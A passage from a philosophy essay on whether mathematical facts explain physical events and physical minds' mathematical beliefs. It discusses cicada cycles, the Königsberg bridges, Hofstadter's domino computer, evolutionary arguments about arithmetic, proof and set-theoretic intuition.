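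Suppose there are predators with cycles of 2, 3, 4 and 6 years, and that every species comes out together in year 0. The number of years between meetings is then the smallest number that both cycles divide:

| Predator's cycle | Years between meetings with a 12-year cicada | Years between meetings with a 13-year cicada |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 26 |
| 3 years | 12 | 39 |
| 4 years | 12 | 52 |
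| 6 years | 12 | 78 |

Over the next 156 years, the 12-year cicadas come out 13 times and meet all four predators every time, for a total of 52 meetings. The 13-year cicadas come out 12 times and have only 6 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 15 meetings. In four of those years (13, 65, 91 and 143) they meet no predators at all. This is because 12 shares divisors with 2, 3, 4 and 6, while a prime shares no divisor above 1 with any smaller number.

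The biology is less certain than the arithmetic. Fraser (2026), in *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, notes that there is no direct evidence for the predators, so the main reason to believe in them is that they would explain the cicadas' cycles. The explanation also depends on starting dates, since a 12-year cicada that emerged in odd years would never meet a 2-year predator that emerged in even years. If we average over all possible starting dates, a 12-year cicada meets each predator exactly as often per emergence as a 13-year cicada does. The hypothesis therefore needs a biological reason for predators to synchronize with the cicadas, perhaps that those that did so had more to eat.

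It is also debatable whether the explanation needs prime numbers. As Fraser reports, Baker later showed that predators with 2-year and 3-year cycles would be enough to explain the 13-year and 17-year cycles. Of the numbers from 12 to 18, only 13 and 17 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3. But 25, which isn't prime, is also divisible by neither, so if cicadas could live that long, a 25-year cycle would avoid these predators just as well.

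### Strawberries and bridges

In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) counts the whole cicada explanation as causal because natural selection is a causal process. He thinks mathematics by itself explains only the narrower fact that cicadas with prime cycles tend to suffer less from predators with periodic cycles than cicadas with composite cycles do.

His simplest example, which Dickson also uses, is a mother who can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children because 23 isn't divisible by 3. A film of her hands would show each failure in detail, but we could watch it many times without seeing why she never succeeds.

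In 1735, Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and nobody had managed to cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk. Leonhard Euler worked out why. Whenever a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. A piece of land with an odd number of bridges must therefore be where her walk starts or ends, so there can be at most two such pieces. In Königsberg all four had an odd number, since one had five bridges and the others had three each, so the walk was impossible. If a gunman had shot everyone who tried, that would also have explained why nobody succeeded, but the explanation would have been causal rather than mathematical.

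### Lange on necessity

Lange thinks mathematical explanations of physical events work by showing that the result was more necessary than ordinary causal laws could make it. If a mother drops a strawberry, it falls because of gravity, which could have been different. But no change to the law of gravity would have let her share 23 strawberries equally among her three children.

He accepts that the number of strawberries is a cause of her failure, because she would have succeeded with 24. But he thinks the number explains the failure by helping to make success mathematically impossible, not by being a cause.

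His account also covers less obvious cases, such as a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. In the simplest kind there are exactly four positions where it can stay at rest, since each half can point straight up or straight down. A physicist can find these positions by calculating the forces. But there is another way to show that there are at least four. Two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so we can represent all the possible positions as points on the surface of a doughnut. If we treat the pendulum's energy as height, we get a landscape of peaks, valleys and passes on that surface, and the pendulum can rest at any of them. A theorem about smooth landscapes of this shape states that

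valleys − passes + peaks = 0.

There must be at least one valley and one peak, and therefore at least two passes, which makes at least four resting positions. The same reasoning applies to double pendulums with springs or uneven weights. If a physicist calculated the forces separately for two very different pendulums, it would look like a coincidence that both had at least four resting positions. Lange concludes that only the mathematical explanation accounts for what they have in common.

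Fraser objects that necessary connections often hold in both directions, whereas explanations usually don't. In his example, another version of Königsberg has six bridges, and the residents regularly take walks that cross each bridge exactly once. From their success we can deduce that either none or exactly two of the land areas have an odd number of bridges. But their success doesn't explain why the bridges are laid out that way.

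Lange answers that the explanation must start from features that make the arrangement what it is, and that having been crossed isn't one of them. Fraser replies that the possibility of crossing the bridges seems just as essential to the arrangement as the number of bridges at each piece of land. Builders decide where the bridges go, and whether anyone can make the walk seems to depend on where they put them. But then the explanation relies on that dependence, when it was supposed to rely on necessity.

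### Dependence on mathematical facts

Christopher Pincock holds that some physical facts depend on mathematical ones, though not causally. Knowles examines his main example, which concerns soap films. Three films that meet along an edge always form angles of 120 degrees, and four such edges that meet at a point form angles of about 109 degrees. Films contract into shapes with as little area as possible, and the mathematician Jean Taylor proved that ideal surfaces which minimise area in a certain sense must meet at exactly these angles. In Pincock's view, real films are instances of these more abstract surfaces, and they meet at these angles because the abstract surfaces do. A plastic model of a soap film might have the same angles, but only because someone built it that way. So Pincock also requires the process that forms the physical object to be relevant to its being an instance of the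 mathematical one.

Knowles asks which mathematical objects soap films are supposed to depend on. Mathematicians can define "minimal" in several slightly different ways, and they can build the space that contains the surfaces out of sets in many different ways. The explanation works equally well with any of these choices. If the films depend on just one of these mathematical facts, nothing seems to explain why they depend on that one, and it would be luck if Taylor's proof were about it. If they depend on all of the facts, each is enough by itself and the others are superfluous. The problem of luck resembles Field's reliability challenge, but it concerns our knowledge of what soap films depend on. Pincock could say that the films depend on a structure that all these objects share. Knowles replies that this would remove only some of the choices, because more than one mathematical property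 could still provide the explanation.

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, instead consider what would have happened if the mathematics had been different. They claim that if 13 had not been prime, those cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles. To assess this claim, we decide what to keep the same, change the mathematical fact, and follow the consequences. We might suppose that 2 times 6 is 13 and adjust just enough of the surrounding arithmetic to avoid a contradiction. If we also keep the match between numbers and lengths of time, a 13-year cicada meets 2-year and 6-year predators every time it comes out, so natural selection no longer favours a 13-year cycle.

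One objection to using counterpossibles in this way is that they lead to absurdities. If 5 + 7 were 13, then since 5 + 7 is 12, 12 would be 13, so 0 would be 1 and all numbers would be equal. Baron and colleagues reply that this reasoning keeps too much of actual arithmetic in place. When we ask what would have happened if John had worn his blue jacket instead of his green one, nobody keeps in place the fact that he wore the green one and concludes that blue would have been green.

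*Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation* raises the worry that if we change the factors of 13, we change the structure of the numbers and are no longer talking about the natural numbers. Baron and colleagues could answer this as they answer a similar worry about 17. They say that if 17 were not prime, it would still come between 16 and 18, and that we can stipulate that we mean 17, just as we can stipulate that we mean Nixon when we imagine him losing an election.

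A more serious objection is that a change in the numbers might not change the cicadas. Knowles has as many fingers as toes, but if he lost a finger he would not lose a toe. Likewise, if 13 had different factors, perhaps numbers would stop matching lengths of time, and the cicadas would carry on as before. Baron and colleagues avoid this result by choosing to keep the match. But we could "show" in the same way that the colour of someone's socks depends on the colour of his shirt, by choosing to keep the two the same.

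This objection seems right if we want evidence that mathematics makes a physical difference. Baron and colleagues don't claim to provide any. They assume that the statements about what would have happened are true and look for a way of evaluating them that gives this result. Their work may show how such explanations would operate if there were any, but it doesn't give an opponent a reason to think there are.

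### The enhanced indispensability argument

If mathematics really does explain physical events, platonists have a new argument for the existence of numbers. Baker is one of its main defenders, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. We should believe in the things that play an indispensable explanatory part in our best scientific theories.
2. Mathematical objects play such a part, for example in explaining the cicadas' cycles.
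3. Therefore, we should believe in mathematical objects.

Philosophers call this the enhanced indispensability argument, because it builds on Quine's argument for numbers but drops his holism. It relies on the idea that if we believe in electrons because of what they explain, we should also believe in numbers if they explain things.

The enhanced argument requires mathematical facts to explain physical things. An opponent of naturalism who defends the explanatory isolation premise by saying that mathematical facts explain nothing physical therefore needs other support for believing in numbers. A naturalist who accepts the argument gets a reason both to believe in numbers and to doubt the isolation premise.

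### Whether mathematics only represents the explanation

The usual objection is that mathematics might be indispensable only for describing what explains an event. Baron's *Unification and Mathematical Explanation in Science* follows the philosopher Juha Saatsi in distinguishing two roles for mathematics. It has a "thick" explanatory role if it is part of the reason something physical happens, and a "thin" one if it only represents that reason. Saatsi points out that we can't tell which role it has just from the fact that scientists would be worse off without it. A walker may need a map to find a valley, for example, even though the map doesn't explain why the valley is there.

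This objection is strong in the cicada case. Thirteen years is 156 months, and 156 isn't prime, yet the cicadas do equally well however we measure their cycle. A supporter of the mathematical explanation can answer that the seasons make years matter to insects in a way that months don't. That may be true, but it is a physical fact about seasons. The cicadas benefit from rarely meeting predators, and we can describe this pattern of meetings without mentioning a number's divisors.

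Aidan Lyon tried to give numbers a larger role in explanation by comparing them to temperature. If we heat water in a sealed flask until the glass cracks, particular molecules break the glass, but the water's temperature guarantees that some molecules or other will do it. Lyon suggests that the fact that 13 is prime similarly guarantees that some causal process or other will produce the cicadas' cycle. Knowles objects that temperature is a property of the water, whereas being prime is a property of a number and doesn't constrain cicadas. The cicadas' cycle rarely overlaps with shorter ones, and this physical property can provide the guarantee that Lyon attributes to primeness.

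Supporters also point out that mathematical explanations are general. The fact that 23 is not divisible by 3 applies to marbles and chairs as well as strawberries. Knowles and Saatsi analyse this generality in terms of the questions an explanation lets us answer about what would have happened in other circumstances. On their view, an explanation is general in this sense when it identifies physical facts on which the result depends. They think mathematics makes those facts easier to grasp but is not one of them.

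Baron looks for a case that would settle the matter. If a single scientific explanation accounted for both a physical fact and a fact of pure mathematics, the two facts would have a reason in common. That reason could not be physical, because mathematical facts would hold even if the physical world were quite different. So it would have to be mathematical, and at least one physical fact would be true partly for mathematical reasons. The argument assumes that mathematical facts have explanations and not just proofs, which some philosophers doubt. It also needs an example from real science, and Baron acknowledges that nobody has identified one.

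The bridges are harder for the representational view. We can explain the walkers' failure without numbers by pairing each arrival with a departure, just as Field can describe 23 strawberries without mentioning the number 23. But we still want to know why no walk could have succeeded. If the reason is that success is logically inconsistent with the layout of the bridges, then logical facts seem to explain the failure in place of mathematical ones. An opponent of naturalism would then have to defend an isolation premise about logical facts.

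### Whether the explanations are causal after all

Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, argue that Lange's examples only look special because he moves the causes out of the answer and into the question. They start by asking why 23 divided by 3 is 7.66..., a purely mathematical question. They then ask why the result isn't a whole number, why 3 doesn't divide 23, why we can't sort 23 objects into three equal collections without breaking any, and finally why a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children. According to Jha and colleagues, the last two questions only restate the same mathematical fact in physical terms.

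Jha and colleagues add that arithmetic applies to strawberries only because strawberries stay whole and separate while someone hands them out. Raindrops, by contrast, merge. Lange treats this stability as an assumption behind the question, whereas Jha and colleagues consider it a hidden causal part of the answer.

They make a similar point about temperature. If temperature varies continuously around the equator, then at any moment two opposite points on it have the same temperature. To see why, take the temperature at some point and subtract the temperature at the opposite point. If we move halfway round the equator, the two points swap places and the difference changes sign, so it must be zero somewhere on the way. But continuity is a physical condition, and physicists have found sudden jumps in temperature at the boundaries between materials. The theorem about the double pendulum also requires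 the energy landscape to be well behaved, and we need to know something about the forces to tell whether it is.

Jha and colleagues conclude that Lange faces a dilemma. If he can always treat the causes as part of the question, then nearly every use of mathematics in science counts as a distinctively mathematical explanation, and the label is of little interest. If he can't, there are no such explanations. In *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2025) denies that his account is inconsistent, that it makes these explanations too common or trivial, and that he manipulates the questions.

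Jha and colleagues are right that the strawberries have to stay whole. But the mother can share 24 whole strawberries equally, so their staying whole can't fully explain why she fails with 23. Jha and colleagues allow for this by saying that the best description may be a mixed explanation, in which mathematics plays a part alongside causes. They leave open how mathematics plays this part, which is much of what the dispute was about.

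### Explaining without making a difference

Fraser thinks we can accept three claims that seem to conflict: explanations show us what things depend on, some explanations of physical events rely on facts of pure mathematics, and nothing physical depends on mathematics. He reconciles them by arguing that a mathematical fact can help us find out what an event depends on without being one of the things it depends on.

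Where people built the bridges in Königsberg obviously determines whether each piece of land has an odd number of them, but it is not obvious what determines whether the walk is possible. Euler's reasoning shows that the odd numbers and the impossibility of the walk must go together. Since both are facts about the same bridges, we can infer that they depend on the same things, a relation that Fraser calls iso-dependence. In the same way, Sam's being 6 feet tall and his being 182.88 centimetres tall depend on the same facts about his body. We can now also see that removing one bridge would make the walk possible, because the two pieces of land it had joined would each have an even number of bridges, leaving only two with an odd number.

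This account also deals with the reversed example. We ordinarily understand how a town comes to have its layout before we understand why a walk is possible, so we use the layout to explain the walk. But suppose architects who knew no mathematics tested each new bridge by walking around until they had a town that people could cross in the right way. Then we could use the fact that the walk is possible to explain why at most two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges. Fraser holds that the direction of explanation depends on which fact we already understand.

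A drawback of this view is that whether something counts as a mathematical explanation depends partly on the audience. Fraser accepts this and distinguishes two senses of "explain". In the first, a fact explains an event if the event depends on it, regardless of what anyone knows. In the second, a fact explains an event to people if it shows them what the event depends on. He thinks mathematical facts explain physical events only in the second sense.

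### Consequences for the isolation premise

Suppose a man in Königsberg tries every Sunday to walk across each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, fails every time, and comes to believe that it can't be done. His failures help to explain his belief. If Euler's theorem is part of why he fails, it is presumably also part of why he holds that belief, even if his mind is purely physical.

On Pincock's account, and on that of Baron and colleagues, physical events depend partly on mathematical facts. If either account applies to the walker, the explanatory isolation premise is false. An opponent of naturalism could instead adopt a narrower premise about beliefs in pure mathematics, but would need a new reason to accept it. Lange's account of necessity also makes the isolation premise false, though a platonist can't simply adopt that account. Lange (2021), in *What Could Mathematics Be for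 It to Function in Distinctively Mathematical Scientific Explanations?*, argues that such explanations can't be genuine if platonism is true, or if mathematics only represents physical facts. He thinks they can be genuine if Aristotelian realism is true, since mathematical properties then belong to physical things. Fraser doubts that this helps, because nobody can alter even an Aristotelian number to see what would happen.

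The premise can still be true if Saatsi and Knowles are right that mathematics only represents the physical facts that explain an event. It can also be true on Fraser's account, because a theorem can show us why the walker failed without being part of why he failed. Jha and colleagues' account is compatible with it too, unless the role they give mathematics in mixed explanations turns out to be more than representation. All these accounts are compatible with the causal isolation premise, since even the philosophers who think that mathematical facts explain physical events don't claim here that they cause them.

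## Whether mathematical facts explain what a physical mind believes

A mathematical fact could help explain a physical event without helping to explain what anyone believes. If Pincock is right about soap films, they met at 120 degrees because of a fact about minimal surfaces long before anybody knew that fact. A naturalist who accepts the link premise needs cases in which people believe a mathematical truth partly because it is true. Philosophers have looked for such cases in calculation, the evolution of the brain, learning and proof, and mathematical intuition. In each case, we can ask whether the mathematical fact helps explain the belief or whether physical things and logic are enough to explain it.

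### A computer made of dominoes

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagines a computer made of toppling dominoes that finds the factors of whole numbers. Suppose we enter a number by standing that many dominoes in an input row and start the machine. It tries to divide the number by 2, 3, 5 and so on. If any division leaves no remainder, a chain of falling dominoes knocks over one particular domino, the alarm.

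When we enter 639, dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing by 3 leaves none, because 639 is 3 times 213, so the alarm falls. When we enter 641, the machine divides by all nine primes from 2 to 23, gets the remainders 1, 2, 1, 4, 3, 4, 12, 14 and 20, and stops with the alarm still standing.

Hofstadter gives two explanations of why the domino is still standing. One is that the domino next to it never fell, because the one before that never fell, and so on back through the machine. The other is "because 641 is prime". *Going loopy over consciousness*, a review in Physics World, calls this the most fundamental explanation and sees "no escape from this argument". The physicist David Deutsch uses the same example in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) to argue that any full explanation of the standing domino has to mention that 641 is prime, and that abstractions like prime numbers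 are therefore real.

Hofstadter retreats from the argument later in the book, saying that consciousness can't push matter around because physical law is enough to determine how matter behaves. According to Numéro Cinq (2010), a literary magazine, he thinks "true causality" ultimately belongs to quantum particles. The Physics World reviewer replies that physical laws can't push anything either, and that they are only predictions and explanations, "and by no means our only ones".

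The reviewer is right about laws, but Hofstadter can say that dominoes push each other and the number 641 doesn't push anything. These positions are compatible if some explanations are not causal, since the dominoes could do all the pushing while the fact that 641 is prime was still part of why the alarm stayed up. The naturalist doesn't need this to be the *most* fundamental explanation, only a genuine one. (Whether a complete physical explanation leaves room for any other depends partly on what "purely physical" means.)

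Even on the reviewer's view, "because 641 is prime" is the right answer only if the machine works. Suppose somebody has removed the domino next to the alarm. Then the alarm will stay up for 641, but it will stay up for 639 as well. A child who says "prime" whatever number the teacher gives her is like the broken machine, and the fact that 641 is prime doesn't explain why she gets that one right. (What makes it true that a machine is dividing, and not just falling over in a complicated way, is a separate problem.)

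### Program explanation

The primeness of 641 might explain the standing domino by guaranteeing that some physical process or other would leave it standing. This idea comes from Jackson and Pettit's *Program Explanation* (1990). A computer program ensures that a certain result will appear on the screen, although electric currents alone produce it. Similarly, a square peg won't go into a round hole whose diameter equals the peg's side. A particular bit of wood at one of the corners stops it, but the peg's squareness guarantees that some bit of wood would stop it.

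Lyon applied this idea to mathematics, and it fits the dominoes better than it fits his example of the cicadas. The alarm will stay up for 641 whether the dominoes are wood or plastic, and whatever order the machine tries the divisors in, which a film of one run wouldn't show.

*An Extra-Mathematical Program Explanation of Color Experience* lists three objections that Saatsi has made to Lyon's examples: they don't fit Jackson and Pettit's account, we can restate them without mathematics, and they leave it mysterious how a mathematical fact is connected with a physical event. The paper also proposes a counterexample from the experience of colour. The second objection is a serious problem for the domino case. A row of 639 dominoes can be rearranged into a full rectangle of 3 rows of 213, but a row of 641 can't be rearranged into any full rectangle with more than one row and more than one column.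 This fact about the dominoes in the input row guarantees that the alarm will stay up. We could even describe the row without the number 641, as Field would.

A platonist can reply that the row won't form a rectangle *because* 641 is prime. Field would say that calling 641 prime is just a convenient way of describing rows like this one. The machine would behave the same way whichever view was right.

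A more general objection, which also applies to mathematical causes, is that every change we could make to the alarm leaves the mathematics as it was. To change the input from 641 to 639, for example, we just take two dominoes out of the input row. The philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski argues that if explaining something means showing what it objectively depends on, there can't be any mathematical explanations. He thinks apparent mathematical explanations are either very abstract descriptions of a mechanism or new ways of conceiving the thing we wanted to explain.

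A similar difficulty arises for the standard definition of explanation in causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how they affect one another. Halpern (2025) points out in *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* that mathematical facts hold in every such model, so the definition treats an agent as already knowing them all, and none of them can be part of an explanation. Halpern solves this by adding impossible worlds where mathematical facts fail, but as we have seen, it is hard to say what would happen in such worlds.

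A defender of Hofstadter's answer could point out that explanations often include things that stay the same. If one dropped cup breaks on a stone floor and another survives on a carpet, gravity doesn't explain the difference, but it is still part of why the first cup broke. However, we can find out what difference gravity makes because it is weaker on the Moon. We can't do this for the fact that 641 is prime, which is true everywhere. This objection is decisive if explanations must always identify something that would have changed the outcome. Lange thinks that some explanations instead show that nothing could have changed it.

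The child who divides 641 by the nine primes is a lot like the working machine. If the fact that 641 is prime helps explain why the domino stays standing, it presumably helps explain her belief as well. If a fact about rows and rectangles is enough to explain the domino, a similar fact may be enough to explain her belief.

### Natural selection

The domino computer divides correctly because somebody arranged the dominoes to do so. Naturalists believe that nobody designed the human brain, so they need another explanation of why it gets simple sums right, and the obvious candidate is natural selection.

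Early humans who added correctly were more likely to survive. For example, suppose one was hiding in some bushes, with a lion on either side. If she believed that one lion and another lion make one lion, she would come out after seeing one leave, and the other would eat her. The philosopher Richard Joyce, who thinks that evolution undermines our moral beliefs, exempts arithmetic for this sort of reason. He says we have no idea how believing that 1 + 1 = 2 could have helped our ancestors unless it was true. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong says much the same about 2 + 3 = 5.

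Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, discusses a creature that is in danger from two lions because it believes that 1 + 1 = 0. He points out that "1 + 1 = 2" is about numbers, whereas what matters to a creature in the bushes is a fact about lions. If there is exactly one lion on the left and exactly one on the right, and no lion is in both places, then there are exactly two lions on the left or right. We can write this without numbers. Let *Lx* mean that *x* is a lion on the left and *Rx* that *x* is a lion on the right. Then:

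[∃x(Lx ∧ ∀z(Lz → z = x)) ∧ ∃y(Ry ∧ ∀z(Rz → z = y)) ∧ ¬∃x(Lx ∧ Rx)] → ∃x∃y[x ≠ y ∧ ∀z((Lz ∨ Rz) ↔ (z = x ∨ z = y))]

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for everything". The formula is a truth of logic, and it would hold even if there were no numbers. Clarke-Doane, who first gave this reply in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012), concludes that we can explain the creature's fate without assuming that 1 + 1 = 2.

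Sinnott-Armstrong and two colleagues objected that this explanation is not general enough. A truth about lions doesn't explain why creatures who could add did better with cliffs, snakes and rivals too. Clarke-Doane considers several answers. One uses second-order logic, which lets us say that the same thing holds for any properties, but many philosophers think our knowledge of second-order logic is as puzzling as our knowledge of arithmetic. Another uses a schema, a pattern with blanks that becomes a logical truth whenever we fill them in. The schema seems to be enough here, because our ancestors met particular lions and particular snakes, and for each encounter there is a logical truth of the right form.

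But if the evolutionary explanation needs only logical truths about lions, it is less clear that natural selection gave us beliefs about numbers. Clarke-Doane himself says evolutionary considerations most clearly suggest that people would have certain beliefs about the things around them. He doesn't think these considerations show that beliefs in pure arithmetic were inevitable.

Even if Joyce is right that every good explanation of why people believe that 1 + 1 = 2 assumes that it is true, this wouldn't show that the fact explains the belief. If the pill from the hotel made a guest believe some complicated truth of logic, the full explanation of her belief would involve digits in a hat and the chemistry of the brain. That explanation would imply the truth she believes, because everything implies every truth of logic, but her belief would have nothing to do with whether it is true. Clarke-Doane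 thinks that people who find Joyce's argument reassuring have confused having evidence for arithmetic, which Quine's holism might supply, with explaining why our arithmetical beliefs are reliable.

### Learning from what we can and can't do

People learn most of what they know about numbers during their own lives. The philosopher Adam Morton, in *learning by doing*, describes someone who reaches into his pocket to count the coins. He puts three fingers on three coins, feels around with his thumb, and finds no more. He learns there are three coins from what he managed to do with his fingers. Morton thinks we learn mathematics in much the same way, by trying out arguments, pictures and definitions and seeing where they lead.

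Morton compares this to wrapping soft plastic around a hard object in the dark. We can't move the object, but we can learn its shape from the ways the plastic will and won't go. But thoughts don't touch numbers the way plastic touches the object it covers, so Morton needs some other way for mathematical facts to shape what we think.

He suggests that mathematical facts are background conditions, like laws of nature. Gravitation is part of why a planet has the orbit it does, but it isn't an event that happened to the planet. We can see that it matters by asking how the orbit would have been different if the planet had been moving faster. We don't have to imagine a universe without gravity. Similarly, a vet who has appointments with five dogs and seven cats has twelve animals on her list, and she would have had eleven if one dog had cancelled. We don't need to ask what would have happened if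 5 + 7 had not been 12 to see that the arithmetic matters.

Morton applies the same reasoning to people who calculate. Suppose a woman works out that the square root of 144 is 12. She might easily have chosen the square root of 169 and got 13, or the cube root of 1,728 and got 12, and she would have been right each time. We can therefore tell that her thinking follows the arithmetic without imagining different arithmetic, just as we can test the domino computer by trying other numbers. This also distinguishes her from the hotel guest, whose pill helps only with the number 8,191.

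Still, this pattern of right answers is what Field wanted platonists to explain. Morton explains it by saying that the mathematical facts constrain her thinking, as gravity constrains planets. But the comparison with gravity has the same weakness here as it did for the dominoes. And for the vet's list, logical truths about dogs and cats seem to be enough of an explanation.

Another of Morton's examples is more persuasive. A woman notices that the digits of 18, 27 and 36 all add up to 9, and wonders whether this is true of every multiple of nine. The digits of 99 add up to 18, but the digits of 18 add up to 9, so perhaps she will always reach 9 if she keeps adding. She looks for an exception and fails to find one. Then she tries some algebra. A three-digit number with digits *a*, *b* and *c* is

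100*a* + 10*b* + *c* = 9(11*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *b* + *c*).

The number is therefore a multiple of 9 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The same reasoning works for longer numbers. So if she starts with a multiple of 9 and keeps adding the digits, she gets smaller and smaller multiples of 9 until she reaches 9 itself.

Morton says that she won't find an exception partly because there isn't one. This seems right, and it makes her like the man in Königsberg who comes to believe that the walk is impossible because he keeps failing. But the result of her search depends only on the numbers she tries. If the first exception had a million digits, she would have had the same experience and might well have formed the same belief. Similarly, computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 quintillion (4 followed by 18 zeros), and the results would have been the same if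 the conjecture failed for some much larger number. She needs the algebra to rule out exceptions among the numbers she hasn't tried.

### Following a proof

It is fairly easy to see how a brain could apply a rule of inference. A student who accepts "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" can go on to accept "*q*" just by recognising a pattern in marks or sounds, as computers also do. It is harder to see how the rule's *validity*, the fact that it never leads from truths to a falsehood, could affect her.

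One possible answer is that the rule's validity helps explain why she uses it and not another. People sometimes reason that if it has rained, the street is wet, and the street is wet, so it has rained. Eventually they find a street that is wet because somebody washed it, and they learn to be more careful. A valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion in this way. So its validity is part of why people keep using and teaching it, and their use of it is part of why they believe the theorems they prove. This explanation doesn't require a non-physical mind.

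An opponent can reply that only particular successes and failures had any effect, and that an invalid rule would also have survived if it had worked on those occasions. This does happen. In 1821 the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof that the sum of a convergent infinite series of continuous functions is continuous. Five years later Niels Henrik Abel pointed out exceptions, and mathematicians eventually worked out what extra condition the theorem needed. The mistake survived for a while because the usual examples didn't expose it. But mathematicians gave it up because it was a mistake, which suggests that validity has some influence on their beliefs in the long run.

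In the simplest proofs, the result seems to be there in the marks themselves. Morton gives the example of 2 + 1 = 3 in Peano arithmetic, where "S" means "the next number after", so that 1 is S0, 2 is SS0 and 3 is SSS0. The proof includes the line

SS0 + S0 = SSS0.

The left side has two S's and then one more, and the right side has three. If a student writes too many or too few, her proof is no longer correct. But the fact that two marks and another mark make three marks could be what stops her, and we can again state that kind of fact using logic alone.

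Longer proofs are different because the fact being proved does not seem to affect the believer at any step. When a student comes to believe that there are infinitely many primes by following Euclid's proof, what matters is that each line follows from earlier ones. These logical relations also help explain why the theorem is true, so her belief and the theorem partly share an explanation. Morton is right that the result is a necessary condition for the success of its proof, but every necessary truth is a necessary condition for everything, so he has to say what makes this one relevant. The logical relations between the lines are a better candidate for explaining her belief.

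McGinn goes further and treats entailment as a kind of causal relation. He finds it "scarcely conceivable" that mathematical truth plays no part in producing mathematical knowledge, but Field and Clarke-Doane have both developed that possibility in some detail.

If this account of proof is right, a naturalist can say that logical facts help explain what a physical mind believes, and so can answer Reppert, who doubted that the laws of logic could be relevant to what a brain does. The account doesn't yet refute the isolation premise, which is about mathematical facts, or explain why we believe the axioms.

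### From counting to the axioms of set theory

In *Mathematical Knowledge and Naturalism*, Sterpetti notes that the number abilities scientists have traced to evolution are very basic and let our ancestors deal with quantities only approximately. He says nobody has given an adequate scientific account of how we get from these abilities to advanced mathematics. He quotes the physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne, who finds it easy to see why some elementary mathematics was useful to our ancestors but very hard to explain in evolutionary terms how people came to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

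The reply to Koons applies here too. Learning and proof can extend mathematical knowledge beyond what evolution explains, provided that facts about what follows from what can influence people and that their proofs start from true axioms.

The axioms of arithmetic are close to things that people can try out. One of them is that every number has a successor, and anyone who has made a row of marks knows that she can usually add another. But she can't go on forever, so she has to form the idea of a process that never has to stop, and she can't learn from any row of marks that such a process is possible.

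Even in set theory, mathematicians can discover that a principle doesn't work. Frege built his account of arithmetic on a principle which implies that for any condition, there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. This seemed obvious to many people. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Frege recognised that his system was inconsistent, and he stopped believing the principle because a contradiction follows from it. This is about as clear a case as we could hope for of a logical fact helping to explain a mathematical belief.

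Set theorists now mostly use a different list of axioms, known as ZFC. They have worked with it for a century without finding a contradiction, and Morton says this is considerable evidence that it is consistent. But Gödel showed that we can't prove this without relying on something at least as strong. Morton adds that the evidence is inductive. For every argument of this kind, there is a very similar one for the consistency of some variant that is in fact inconsistent. He concludes that if we know ZFC is consistent, we know it differently from how we know its theorems.

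Even if we knew exactly which axioms are consistent with one another, we couldn't tell from that alone which sets exist. Gödel proved in 1938 that adding the continuum hypothesis to the standard axioms can't introduce a contradiction unless there was one already. In 1963 Paul Cohen proved the same about adding its negation. So if mathematicians learn only by finding contradictions, they will never learn whether the hypothesis is true. The same is true of any axiom that the others neither prove nor refute.

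Field has a related doubt about whether the uses of mathematics can explain why mathematicians are reliable, since scientists apply only a fairly small part of mathematics. Clarke-Doane answers as he did about safety, by reasoning from the applied part to the rest and leaving questions like the continuum hypothesis open. Being agnostic about the standard axioms, which imply that there are sets far larger than anything in physics, is less comfortable.

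Another possibility is that there is no single right answer for these routes to miss. The nineteenth-century mathematician Leopold Kronecker is supposed to have remarked that God made the whole numbers and everything else is the work of man. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, describes his position as a partial vindication of this view. He thinks there is one true arithmetic but "myriad variations on other structures". If so, mathematicians who study sets may need to track only consistency. But arithmetic still needs a separate account, since a consistent theory of numbers could be false.

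### Intuitions partly made up of what they are about

Gödel thought we have something like a perception of sets, because the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". If we could see that an axiom is true, we wouldn't need to infer it from what people can and can't do. But Gödel didn't explain how such a perception would work.

Chudnoff (2012), in *Awareness of Abstract Objects*, tries to explain how an intuition can depend on an abstract object without being caused by it. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, but his death didn't *cause* her to be one, because it is part of what her being a widow consists in. Chudnoff admits that this example doesn't tell us much about intuitions, and finds a better model in naive realism, a theory of perception which holds that when you see a tree, the tree itself is part of what makes up your experience. He suggests that an intuition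 can likewise be partly made up of the abstract object it depends on.

One of his examples is the fact that (*a* + *b*)² is never less than 4*ab*. Four rectangles, each *a* long and *b* wide, fit around the inside edge of a square whose sides have length *a* + *b*, leaving a small square uncovered in the middle. If *a* is 5 and *b* is 3, the big square has an area of 64, the rectangles cover 60, and the hole has an area of 4. As *a* and *b* get closer together, the hole shrinks, and it disappears when they are equal. Once you have pictured this, you seem to see why the inequality is true as well as believing it.

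Chudnoff thinks that the picture and the thoughts that go with it are parts of the intuition. They make up an intuition only when they are arranged in the right way, just as bicycle parts make up a bicycle only when they are put together properly. The arrangement has to make one abstract object stand out from the others you might have been thinking about, in this case the function that gives the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and 4*ab*. We can't say what the arrangement is without mentioning that function, and in this sense the function is part of what makes up the intuition.

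He also applies this to the axiom of set theory that sets with the same members are the same set. Two committees can have the same members and still be different, because they have different jobs. If we think about how sets differ from committees, the axiom comes to seem obviously true. Chudnoff would say that we have become aware of the property of being a set.

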